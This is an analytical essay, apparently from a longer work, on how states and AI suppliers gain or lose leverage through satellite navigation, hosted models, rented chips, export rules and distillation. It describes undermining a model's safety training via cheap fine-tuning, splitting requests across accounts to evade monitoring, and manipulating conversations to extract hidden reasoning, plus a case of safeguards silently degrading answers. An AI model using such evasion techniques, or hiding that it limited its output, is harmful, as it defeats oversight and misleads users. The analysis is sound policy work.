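Whatever happened in 1999, fear of being denied GPS influenced the governments that built alternatives to it. Russia's system, GLONASS, was a poor substitute at the time, because lack of money had left it with fewer than ten working satellites by 2001.

| System | Decision to build | Service | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | China from 2000, Asia-Pacific from 2012, worldwide from 2020 | 6, 18 and 26 |
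| Galileo (European Union) | 2002 | Worldwide from December 2016 | 14 |
| NavIC (India) | 2006 | India and its surroundings, with seven satellites in orbit by 2016 | 10 |

European ministers released the main development money for Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the open GPS signal had become accurate, so poor accuracy cannot have been their main reason. The European Commission had argued in 1999 that Europe's transport should not depend on a system under foreign military control, and that European companies should share in a growing market. The commercial argument would have applied even if Europe had fully trusted the supplier.

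The United States tried to talk the Europeans out of building Galileo, their own satellite navigation system. It was particularly worried that Galileo's planned signal would overlap with a new military GPS signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo in a war zone without harming their own signal. Under an agreement of June 2004, Europe changed its signal. Europe got a navigation service that Washington could not switch off, and the United States kept the ability to jam it locally. The two sides were bargaining over leverage, as in Chadefaux's model, and the agreement hardly reduced the benefit of the service.

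But Galileo did not end Europe's dependence on American services. By 2023, half a century after the dispute over Symphonie, Europe was short of rockets, and the European Commission signed a €180 million deal for the American company SpaceX to launch Galileo satellites, as The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports. Europe's own rocket, Ariane 6, first flew in July 2024, but European firms managed only seven launches in 2025, compared with 193 from the United States.

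For China the best-known episode is the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996. Chinese engineers had proposed the BeiDou navigation system in the 1980s and China had approved its first version in 1994, so the crisis cannot have started the project. A retired Chinese officer told the South China Morning Post in 2009 that the army had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan because the GPS signal was interrupted, and that this humiliation persuaded China to build its own system. This is only one person's recollection from thirteen years later, but the crisis may well have strengthened the case for extending a small regional system to the whole world.

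China also tried a shared system. It joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million, but Europe excluded it from the encrypted service and from important decisions. Like Iran in Eurodif, China found that contributing money did not give it access to the part of the technology it cared about most, and it then concentrated on BeiDou.

India approved NavIC seven years after Kargil, and the story of the refusal has since become part of the official and popular case for it. Whether or not the story is true, a government planning for war has reason to worry about any signal that a foreign military can switch off, and Clinton had publicly confirmed that the United States could do so.

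Using GPS taught these countries a lot about receivers, because the United States publishes the format of the open signal, but much less about the satellites. The hardest part to make is an atomic clock that stays accurate in orbit for years, and both Europe and India bought clocks from the same Swiss company. All three clocks on India's first NavIC satellite failed. India launched its first domestically made clock in 2023, but by the middle of 2025 only four of its satellites could still be used for positioning, the minimum a receiver needs.

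An ordinary phone now uses GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS together, and its owner would hardly notice if one of them stopped. Each of the four governments built its own system to protect itself against a cut-off, and together the systems free users worldwide from depending on a single supplier, at no charge. An army can still deny the signals to everyone nearby by jamming them all at once.

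## Hosted AI models and rented computers

The supplier of a hosted AI model receives every request, decides whether to answer it, and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the United States broadcasts GPS without knowing who receives the signal. Hosting keeps the model out of the customer's hands more reliably than a sealed casing protects a centrifuge. Hosting works less well if the customer can gain power from the answers alone. A customer that wants more than answers can rent chips and train its own model on them.

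### What the customer gets

A customer sends a hosted model text, images or files and gets back answers. It can also use *agents*, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program. The customer keeps the output but never receives the weights, so it cannot copy the model or run it after a ban. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers can also change the version behind an API without notice, whereas a model on the customer's own computers stays the same.

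Customers normally cannot remove the model's limits either. But some suppliers let them *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and at a cost of less than $0.20. A supplier can screen the examples and test the altered model, but a customer who can fine-tune the model has some of the power that hosting was meant to withhold.

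Hosting also saves customers the cost of hardware. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, running the downloadable Chinese model DeepSeek v3 took eight Nvidia chips costing about $256,000, plus servers and electricity. Anthropic then charged $15 per million *tokens* (pieces of words) for the output of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so $256,000 bought about 17 billion tokens. Hosted access is cheaper for the many customers who would never need that many. But a government that feared a cut-off could easily afford eight chips, given that Russia's first centrifuge plant in China cost about $150 million.

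### How the supplier keeps control

The idea of controlling a model by hosting it goes back to Shevlane's 2022 paper on structured access. In practice, the supplier can start by asking a new customer who it is, who owns it and what it wants the model for. Each request then carries a secret key that ties it to an account. But someone can steal a key, and a banned customer can buy through a front company, so the supplier may know only the name on the account.

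Suppliers also limit how many requests each customer can send in a given time. This does little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, but it helps more when the harm requires many requests, as with automated hacking or distillation (training another model on the hosted model's answers).

Monitoring software can check requests and answers as they pass, block some and store others for staff to review. But it has to infer the customer's purpose from the text, and a request to find a flaw in network software may come from the network's owner or an intruder. An attacker can also split a job into harmless-looking questions spread over several accounts.

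Monitoring can also expose the secrets of honest customers. A ministry that drafts its negotiating position with a foreign model shows that position to a foreign company. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms inspectors applies here, since monitoring that reassures the supplier may also reveal things the customer has good reason to hide. The supplier of a hosted model usually does its own monitoring, whereas at Tarapur the IAEA took over inspection from the United States.

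Some suppliers offer tiers of access. A security company that has passed extra checks might get a model that refuses fewer requests, or one that the public cannot use. The supplier then does not have to restrict every customer as tightly as the most dangerous one. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and foreign customers may suspect that the decision depends more on nationality than on conduct.

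The last control is revocation. A supplier can immediately block an account, a country or everyone, which deters misuse but also gives well-behaved customers reason to worry. The decision may not be the supplier's own. In June 2026, for example, a directive suspended foreign access to two models.

### Can answers alone confer leverage?

Withholding a model's weights protects the supplier's position only if power comes from possessing the model. If a customer can get a decisive discovery or a military advantage by querying the hosted model, the customer has leverage without the weights.

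In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer. The company's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. The startup did not build the model, but it would keep the proof if Anthropic closed its account.

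Proving a theorem doesn't coerce anyone, but a government could use the same problem-solving ability against an adversary's software or codes. Anthropic, the supplier, also chose who could use the unreleased model, so the result depended partly on its judgement about its customers.

Military use is closer to coercion in the ordinary sense. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, though it is unclear how much Claude contributed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children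 at a school. The case suggests that an army can gain military power from a model it does not own, and that the supplier may not know what the model was used for. It is not evidence that hosted access arms foreign states, because the customer was the supplier's own government.

In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, however, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks (Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

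That result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but newer models are much more capable, and a government with a weapons programme would employ trained biologists. A trial of this size could also miss a real effect. If, for illustration, half the novices worked without a model and 10 per cent of them finished, about 28 per cent of those with a model would have had to finish for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement.

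The proof and the trial are easy to reconcile, because a proof or a program is finished once the model has written it, while a biology experiment still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Use of a model alone therefore confers the most leverage in fields such as software and computer attacks, where the model's output is the finished product.

The leverage a country gets from a hosted model also depends on whom it is used against. A country can use the model against its neighbours for as long as the supplier allows, but it cannot count on the model in a dispute with the supplier's own government, which might end access on the first day. In Fearon's model, hosted access can change the odds between two customers while hardly changing the odds between a customer and the supplier. However, a customer that loses access can still use work the model has already done, such as attack software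 that runs without the model.

### Renting the chips instead

A tenant in a data centre decides how to use the computing power it rents. It can run any model whose weights it holds, or train a new one and send the weights home as a file. If weights are more like an enrichment plant than like fuel, the tenant has gained the equivalent of a plant, and the provider cannot take it back by ending the rental.

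| | Hosted model | Rented chips | Downloaded weights on own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the model | Only as the supplier permits | Yes, if the tenant holds the weights | Yes |
| Training a new model | No, apart from distillation | Yes, with enough chips | Yes, with enough chips |
| What the supplier can see | Requests and answers | Chip use, power and network traffic | Nothing |
| After a cut-off | Past work remains | Past work and trained weights remain | The model keeps running |

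The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and renting has been a much cheaper way around the ban than smuggling. A B300, Nvidia's top chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to the startup Liquid Compute, cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). On the grey market in Shenzhen, a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million. If the server holds the usual eight chips, the same money would rent eight B300s for nearly seven years.

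A data centre operator can learn something about its tenants, but much less than the host of a model can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that billing records already show how many chips a tenant uses, for how long and how they are connected. Software can then guess the type of work from power consumption and network traffic. It has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when tenants were not trying to hide it, but nobody has systematically tested it against tenants who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a tenant spreads training over several providers.

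Even if an operator of rented computers correctly detects that a customer is training a model, it does not learn what the model is for. It can only decide whether to rent out the chips and to whom, whereas the host of a model can refuse a request for attack code and still answer one about crop diseases.

### The American rule on remote access

American export regulations used to exclude computing power provided through the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised as much in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to acquire advanced American chips, even through a subsidiary abroad, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy the same chips and rent them to that company.

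Pressure to close the gap had been building. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting the chips themselves to China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) had already required applicants for some chip licences to list their remote users in China and seven other places.

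The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced American chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. The bureau decides applications case by case.

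"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, a year's work would come to

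760 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk at about that amount of training. The leading models take far more. The rule therefore applies to rentals that could produce a serious competitor, but not to small customers.

A company could avoid the rule by renting just under the limit from several unconnected operators, because the threshold applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as one. Training across unconnected data centres would be slower and harder, though. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so a company might pass off a language model as a recommender system. Ansari's 95 per cent figure is for telling AI training apart from other work, which is probably easier than telling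 one AI system from another.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator can keep running the chips it has, so the main threat is that it will get no more. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. India had longer, about two years, to accept the 1978 Act's new conditions, but an operator that relied on the 2009 advice has much the same complaint, that the supplier changed the terms after the buyer had committed.

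Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. Whatever the intention, this favours American companies keeping the chips and providing the host country with the service.

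Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The government has told 117 approved projects to comply. A recipient in this position risks being cut off because of other buyers' conduct as well as its own. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion.

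The early market figures are harder to interpret. The rental price of a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, and Liquid Compute's chief executive said that Asian data centres were offering American buyers capacity meant for Chinese ones. But the rule had been public for only eight days of that period, and the price was still far above the $4.55 charged a year earlier. New orders for the chip take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. With demand that strong, many operators can probably replace their Chinese customers, and the Chinese companies would bear the lasting loss.

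The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the general policy in terms similar to those of Atoms for Peace. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes without letting anyone use it against American security. With rented chips, it is pursuing that aim mainly by distinguishing between customers, since it has little means of telling legitimate uses from harmful ones.

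### China's draft controls

A month earlier, on 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls focused on the technology behind models and chips. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Companies could still export technologies in the restricted category if they followed the rules.

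AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of a model that contains restricted technology but excludes access through an API. The draft also excludes access through websites and apps. A foreign bank could keep sending questions to a model in China, but a developer might need permission to install the same model in the bank's own data centre.

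American law has long treated hosted software in a similar way. According to Wiley, the bureau held that a company exported nothing when it let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they could not download it. The November rule narrows that position and repeals an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and that the government never enforced. The United States is now concentrating on chips and China on models, but both mainly restrict things that a foreign recipient could keep.

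China's commerce ministry presents its draft export controls as routine management of the technology trade that is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The draft already has some effect, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list is in force, ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which would still give Beijing a say over releases that many foreign users now take for granted.

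### Open-weight models as own supply

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights for anyone to download. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models that the public can use. They are further behind the leading American companies' best models, because those companies also have stronger models they have not released. A delay of some months hardly matters for most work, but it matters more in computer security, where the side with the newer model may find a flaw before the other side can repair it.

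Gomes argues that restricting access pushes users towards downloadable models and settings where nobody supervises them. A refused customer may run a downloaded model at home, turn to a provider outside Western regulation or buy smuggled chips. In each case the supplier can no longer see what the customer is doing, and a downloaded model may have no working safeguards. As with other technologies, refusing customers can lead them to set up their own supply, but with AI models this costs much less.

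The mechanism is plausible, but Gomes's evidence for it is mixed. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that buyers evade chip controls. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited, but many of those staff were presumably using another company's hosted model. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on the sharing site Hugging Face by 2025. Many people choose downloadable models because they are cheap or private, so the site's growth does not show how many users came because someone had refused them access.

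A supplier could accept the whole argument and still restrict access. If it wants to keep the most dangerous capability from an adversary for another six months, it can still succeed even if the adversary finds a weaker substitute. But if it wants to watch how people use AI, or to keep foreign governments dependent on its services, it loses some of that ability with every customer that leaves. The argument is therefore strongest against broad bans on ordinary customers, who pose little danger and have good reason to find a supplier that will not cut them off.

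Gomes would rather govern the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body loosely modelled on the IAEA. That alternative is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Downloaded weights also need chips to run on. Small models work on an ordinary computer, but only 39 countries host public cloud facilities, and 30 of those have facilities that offer AI chips, according to a 2024 study that Gomes quotes. A government that wants its own supply of advanced AI would probably now combine a Chinese model with American chips. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese and American governments both moved to tighten control over what their countries supply.

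## Copying a model through its answers

A customer of a hosted model can train another model on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. When a customer does it against the supplier's terms, it is a form of conversion. The customer needs only the answers the model produces in normal use, whereas Khan needed drawings to copy a centrifuge.

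### Teacher and student

The model that supplies the answers is the *teacher*, and the one in training is the *student*. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores the answers. It throws out the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains the student on the rest. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual choice more likely. Training reduces the sum

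loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Distillation originally meant something narrower. In a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student model learned to match all the teacher's probabilities, including those of the words the teacher did not choose. Customers of a hosted model don't normally see these probabilities, so they have to train the student on the text alone. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the current practice.

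A teacher can also score a student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This is *reinforcement learning* with the teacher as judge, and it can improve the student without training it on any text the teacher wrote.

### What the student gains

Early results suggested that models trained on another model's answers mostly picked up its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models hardly improved on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

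Student models gained much more once teacher models began to write out their reasoning. A *reasoning trace* is the series of steps a model works through before it answers, and a student trained on traces can learn how to reach an answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on just 1,000 questions, with traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The student went from solving 8 to 15 of 30 problems from a hard American mathematics competition. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose less, from 49 to 57 per cent.

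The paper that introduced *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares distillation with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an open model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, after which it solved 47 per cent of the same competition problems. When they instead trained the open model on 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, it solved 73 per cent. The paper adds that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

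*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li et al., 2025) found that a student model learns mainly from the structure of a reasoning trace. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only about 3 per cent, while shuffling the steps lowered it much more. A student can learn tool use in a similar way, because a record of an agent opening a file, running a test and fixing the error is also a demonstration.

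These student models already knew a lot of mathematics and learned to use it better. A student cannot learn facts from answers that do not contain them, and one that already reasons well has less to gain. The results therefore do not show how much a leading laboratory would get from the same data. Lambert writes in Interconnects that some teacher models unexpectedly make a student worse. Training the best models also requires reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which uses a lot of chips and which another company's model cannot supply.

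The teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the distilled model either. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that they do not, and that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or computer-attack capabilities even if the collected answers hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for the second claim, but it is plausible, since general reasoning helps with almost any task. If it is true, a supplier cannot keep a distilled model from gaining these capabilities just by refusing dangerous questions.

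### The February 2026 disclosure

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies reached it through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with other customers' requests.

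DeepSeek's share was small, and part of it was having Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, concentrated on programming and tool use. In September Anthropic published higher counts and named four more companies. One of them, SenseTime, had bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic gave no count for it.

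| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |

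Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. The evidence is detailed, but most of it is in Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI gave the US Congress a similar account of DeepSeek's conduct towards OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

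Even the counts depend on what the supplier has detected so far. In a letter to US lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Its September figure for May to July is equivalent to about 1.6 million a day. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported the accusation in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is widely used, but that does not answer the charge of using false accounts. SenseTime was also among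 the companies Anthropic named in September.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens. Assuming a large model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the collected text would be about 0.2 per cent of the size of that training data.

Such a small share can still matter because developers use distilled answers mostly in a later stage of training, which takes much less data. They first train a model on a huge amount of ordinary text to give it general knowledge. Then, in *post-training*, they use a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach it to reason, program and use tools. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 held 20 billion tokens, so adding 32 billion would have more than doubled it. Lambert assumes longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and gets a total of 150 to 400 billion. In Interconnects, he calls that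 enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully.

The data is also cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of Claude's output in early 2025, so 32 billion tokens would have cost $480,000.

But the number of exchanges does not measure how much capability was transferred. Many exchanges repeat nearly the same request, and others never become training text. Zhipu used most of one batch of three million to clean up material it had already collected. An exchange in which Claude grades an answer may contain only a few useful tokens and still guide training. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. That may be right, since DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model. But the number alone does not prove it, because the *s1* student improved greatly after training on 1,000 examples.

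Measuring the gain from the collected answers would require training the same model with and without them. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models.

### Extraction or their own research?

Anthropic said in February that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It concluded that their progress does not show that they can innovate their way around American chip controls. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has two reasons to give a high estimate of how much their progress depends on copying.

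Lambert agreed that Anthropic had cause for concern but doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Their published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning, and working out how to use another model's answers is itself a research problem. But his February essay in Interconnects responded to a disclosure of 16 million exchanges, and the September counts total about 190 million.

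Some of the conduct Anthropic described in September suggests that the companies had a lot to gain from Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, according to Anthropic. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's army, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, and the material went to an American company instead. Moonshot may have wanted to give better answers, collect training data or ease the load on its scarce chips. A company with an equally good model and plenty of chips would have had little reason to take the risk.

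MiniMax's behaviour also shows that a developer relying on distillation needs continued access to newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A student model keeps what it has learned after its developer loses access, but the teacher model's successor will soon surpass it.

Critics also question whether Anthropic is in a position to complain. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on pirated books. This is a reasonable objection to the company's moral tone, but it is irrelevant to how much the Chinese models gained.

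The Just Security article concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much the companies gain from copying, but it still calls for the US government to act. It argues that account bans alone leave the companies with much to gain and almost nothing to lose. It proposes restricting exports to them, then their access to American cloud computing, and finally imposing full financial sanctions if they do not stop. But it also warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, so the US government should have a rough estimate of the gain before it risks that supply.

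### The delayed models of November 2026

Z.ai had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by late that month, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on remote access to chips could push the release into 2027.

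Moonshot was worried about chips and expected that losing all its computing abroad would lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to a year or more. That would put the release of Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which also cites a report that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for the previous model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in an Indonesian data centre.

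The most useful figure comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the leading American models and that the lag could grow to nine months without any distillation (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). On that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. That would make it a significant part of DeepSeek's position, as Anthropic says, but a company that would be only nine months behind without it must also be doing a lot of good research. The forecast is second-hand, but DeepSeek's researchers have better information than any outsider.

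The timing helps a little to separate the two causes. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, when GLM-5.5 must already have been running late for a November release, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay. Anthropic had announced much stronger defences on 12 October, early enough that they could have contributed. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as Z.ai's previous models, and a project that size can run late for other reasons. Insiders may also prefer to blame American measures for their own mistakes. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times larger. If so, Z.ai's own research was making up for some of what it had lost.

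The causes are also hard to separate because distilled data and chips can replace each other. A developer without a teacher has to generate and check more of its own examples, which takes chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 6 units of computing with distilled data and 12 without, and that the developer has 1 unit a month. With distilled data, the model takes 6 months. Losing either distillation or half the chips raises that to 12 months, and losing both raises it to 24. Each loss alone adds 6 months, but together they add 18, and there is no correct way to assign the extra 6 to either measure.

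### What the defences cost honest users

Suppliers now try to identify distillers by their patterns of use, check the identity of suspicious customers, ban whole networks of accounts at once, and share warning signs with each other. The other main defence is to make the answers less useful for training, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, whose operators extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models, without breaking into any system.

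O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, which supports the decision to hide the exact traces.

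Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of data taken fell by around 90 to 99 per cent. A supplier can measure only the copying it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even a true reduction of 90 per cent would leave a campaign as large as Alibaba's with about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu gave up on copying the computer-security abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

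These defences create problems for honest customers. O'Shei objects that users are charged for reasoning they cannot read, and that a reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an agent working alone has gone wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have alarmed users. Customers who build agents sometimes need to edit earlier parts of a conversation. On its newest models, Anthropic rejects such edits by default when they change the context of the model's reasoning, although it acknowledges that the edits have legitimate uses and offers ways around the restriction.

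False alarms are another problem. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told users it had done so. But it did not tell users when separate safeguards, aimed at work on developing leading language models, had affected an answer. A researcher could therefore have mistaken a deliberately limited answer for the model's best.

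Anthropic apologised on 11 June and made those safeguards visible too. In the statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had hidden them because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests. When a developer shows honest users why they got a worse answer, distillers also learn which requests to change.

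## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no licence and no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

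### One model with two sets of limits

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The public version, Fable 5, therefore passes requests about computer security to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software.

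Glasswing had started in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In early June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200. The newcomers included NATO, Samsung and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited by Capital Brief.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday and took effect at once. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

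| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
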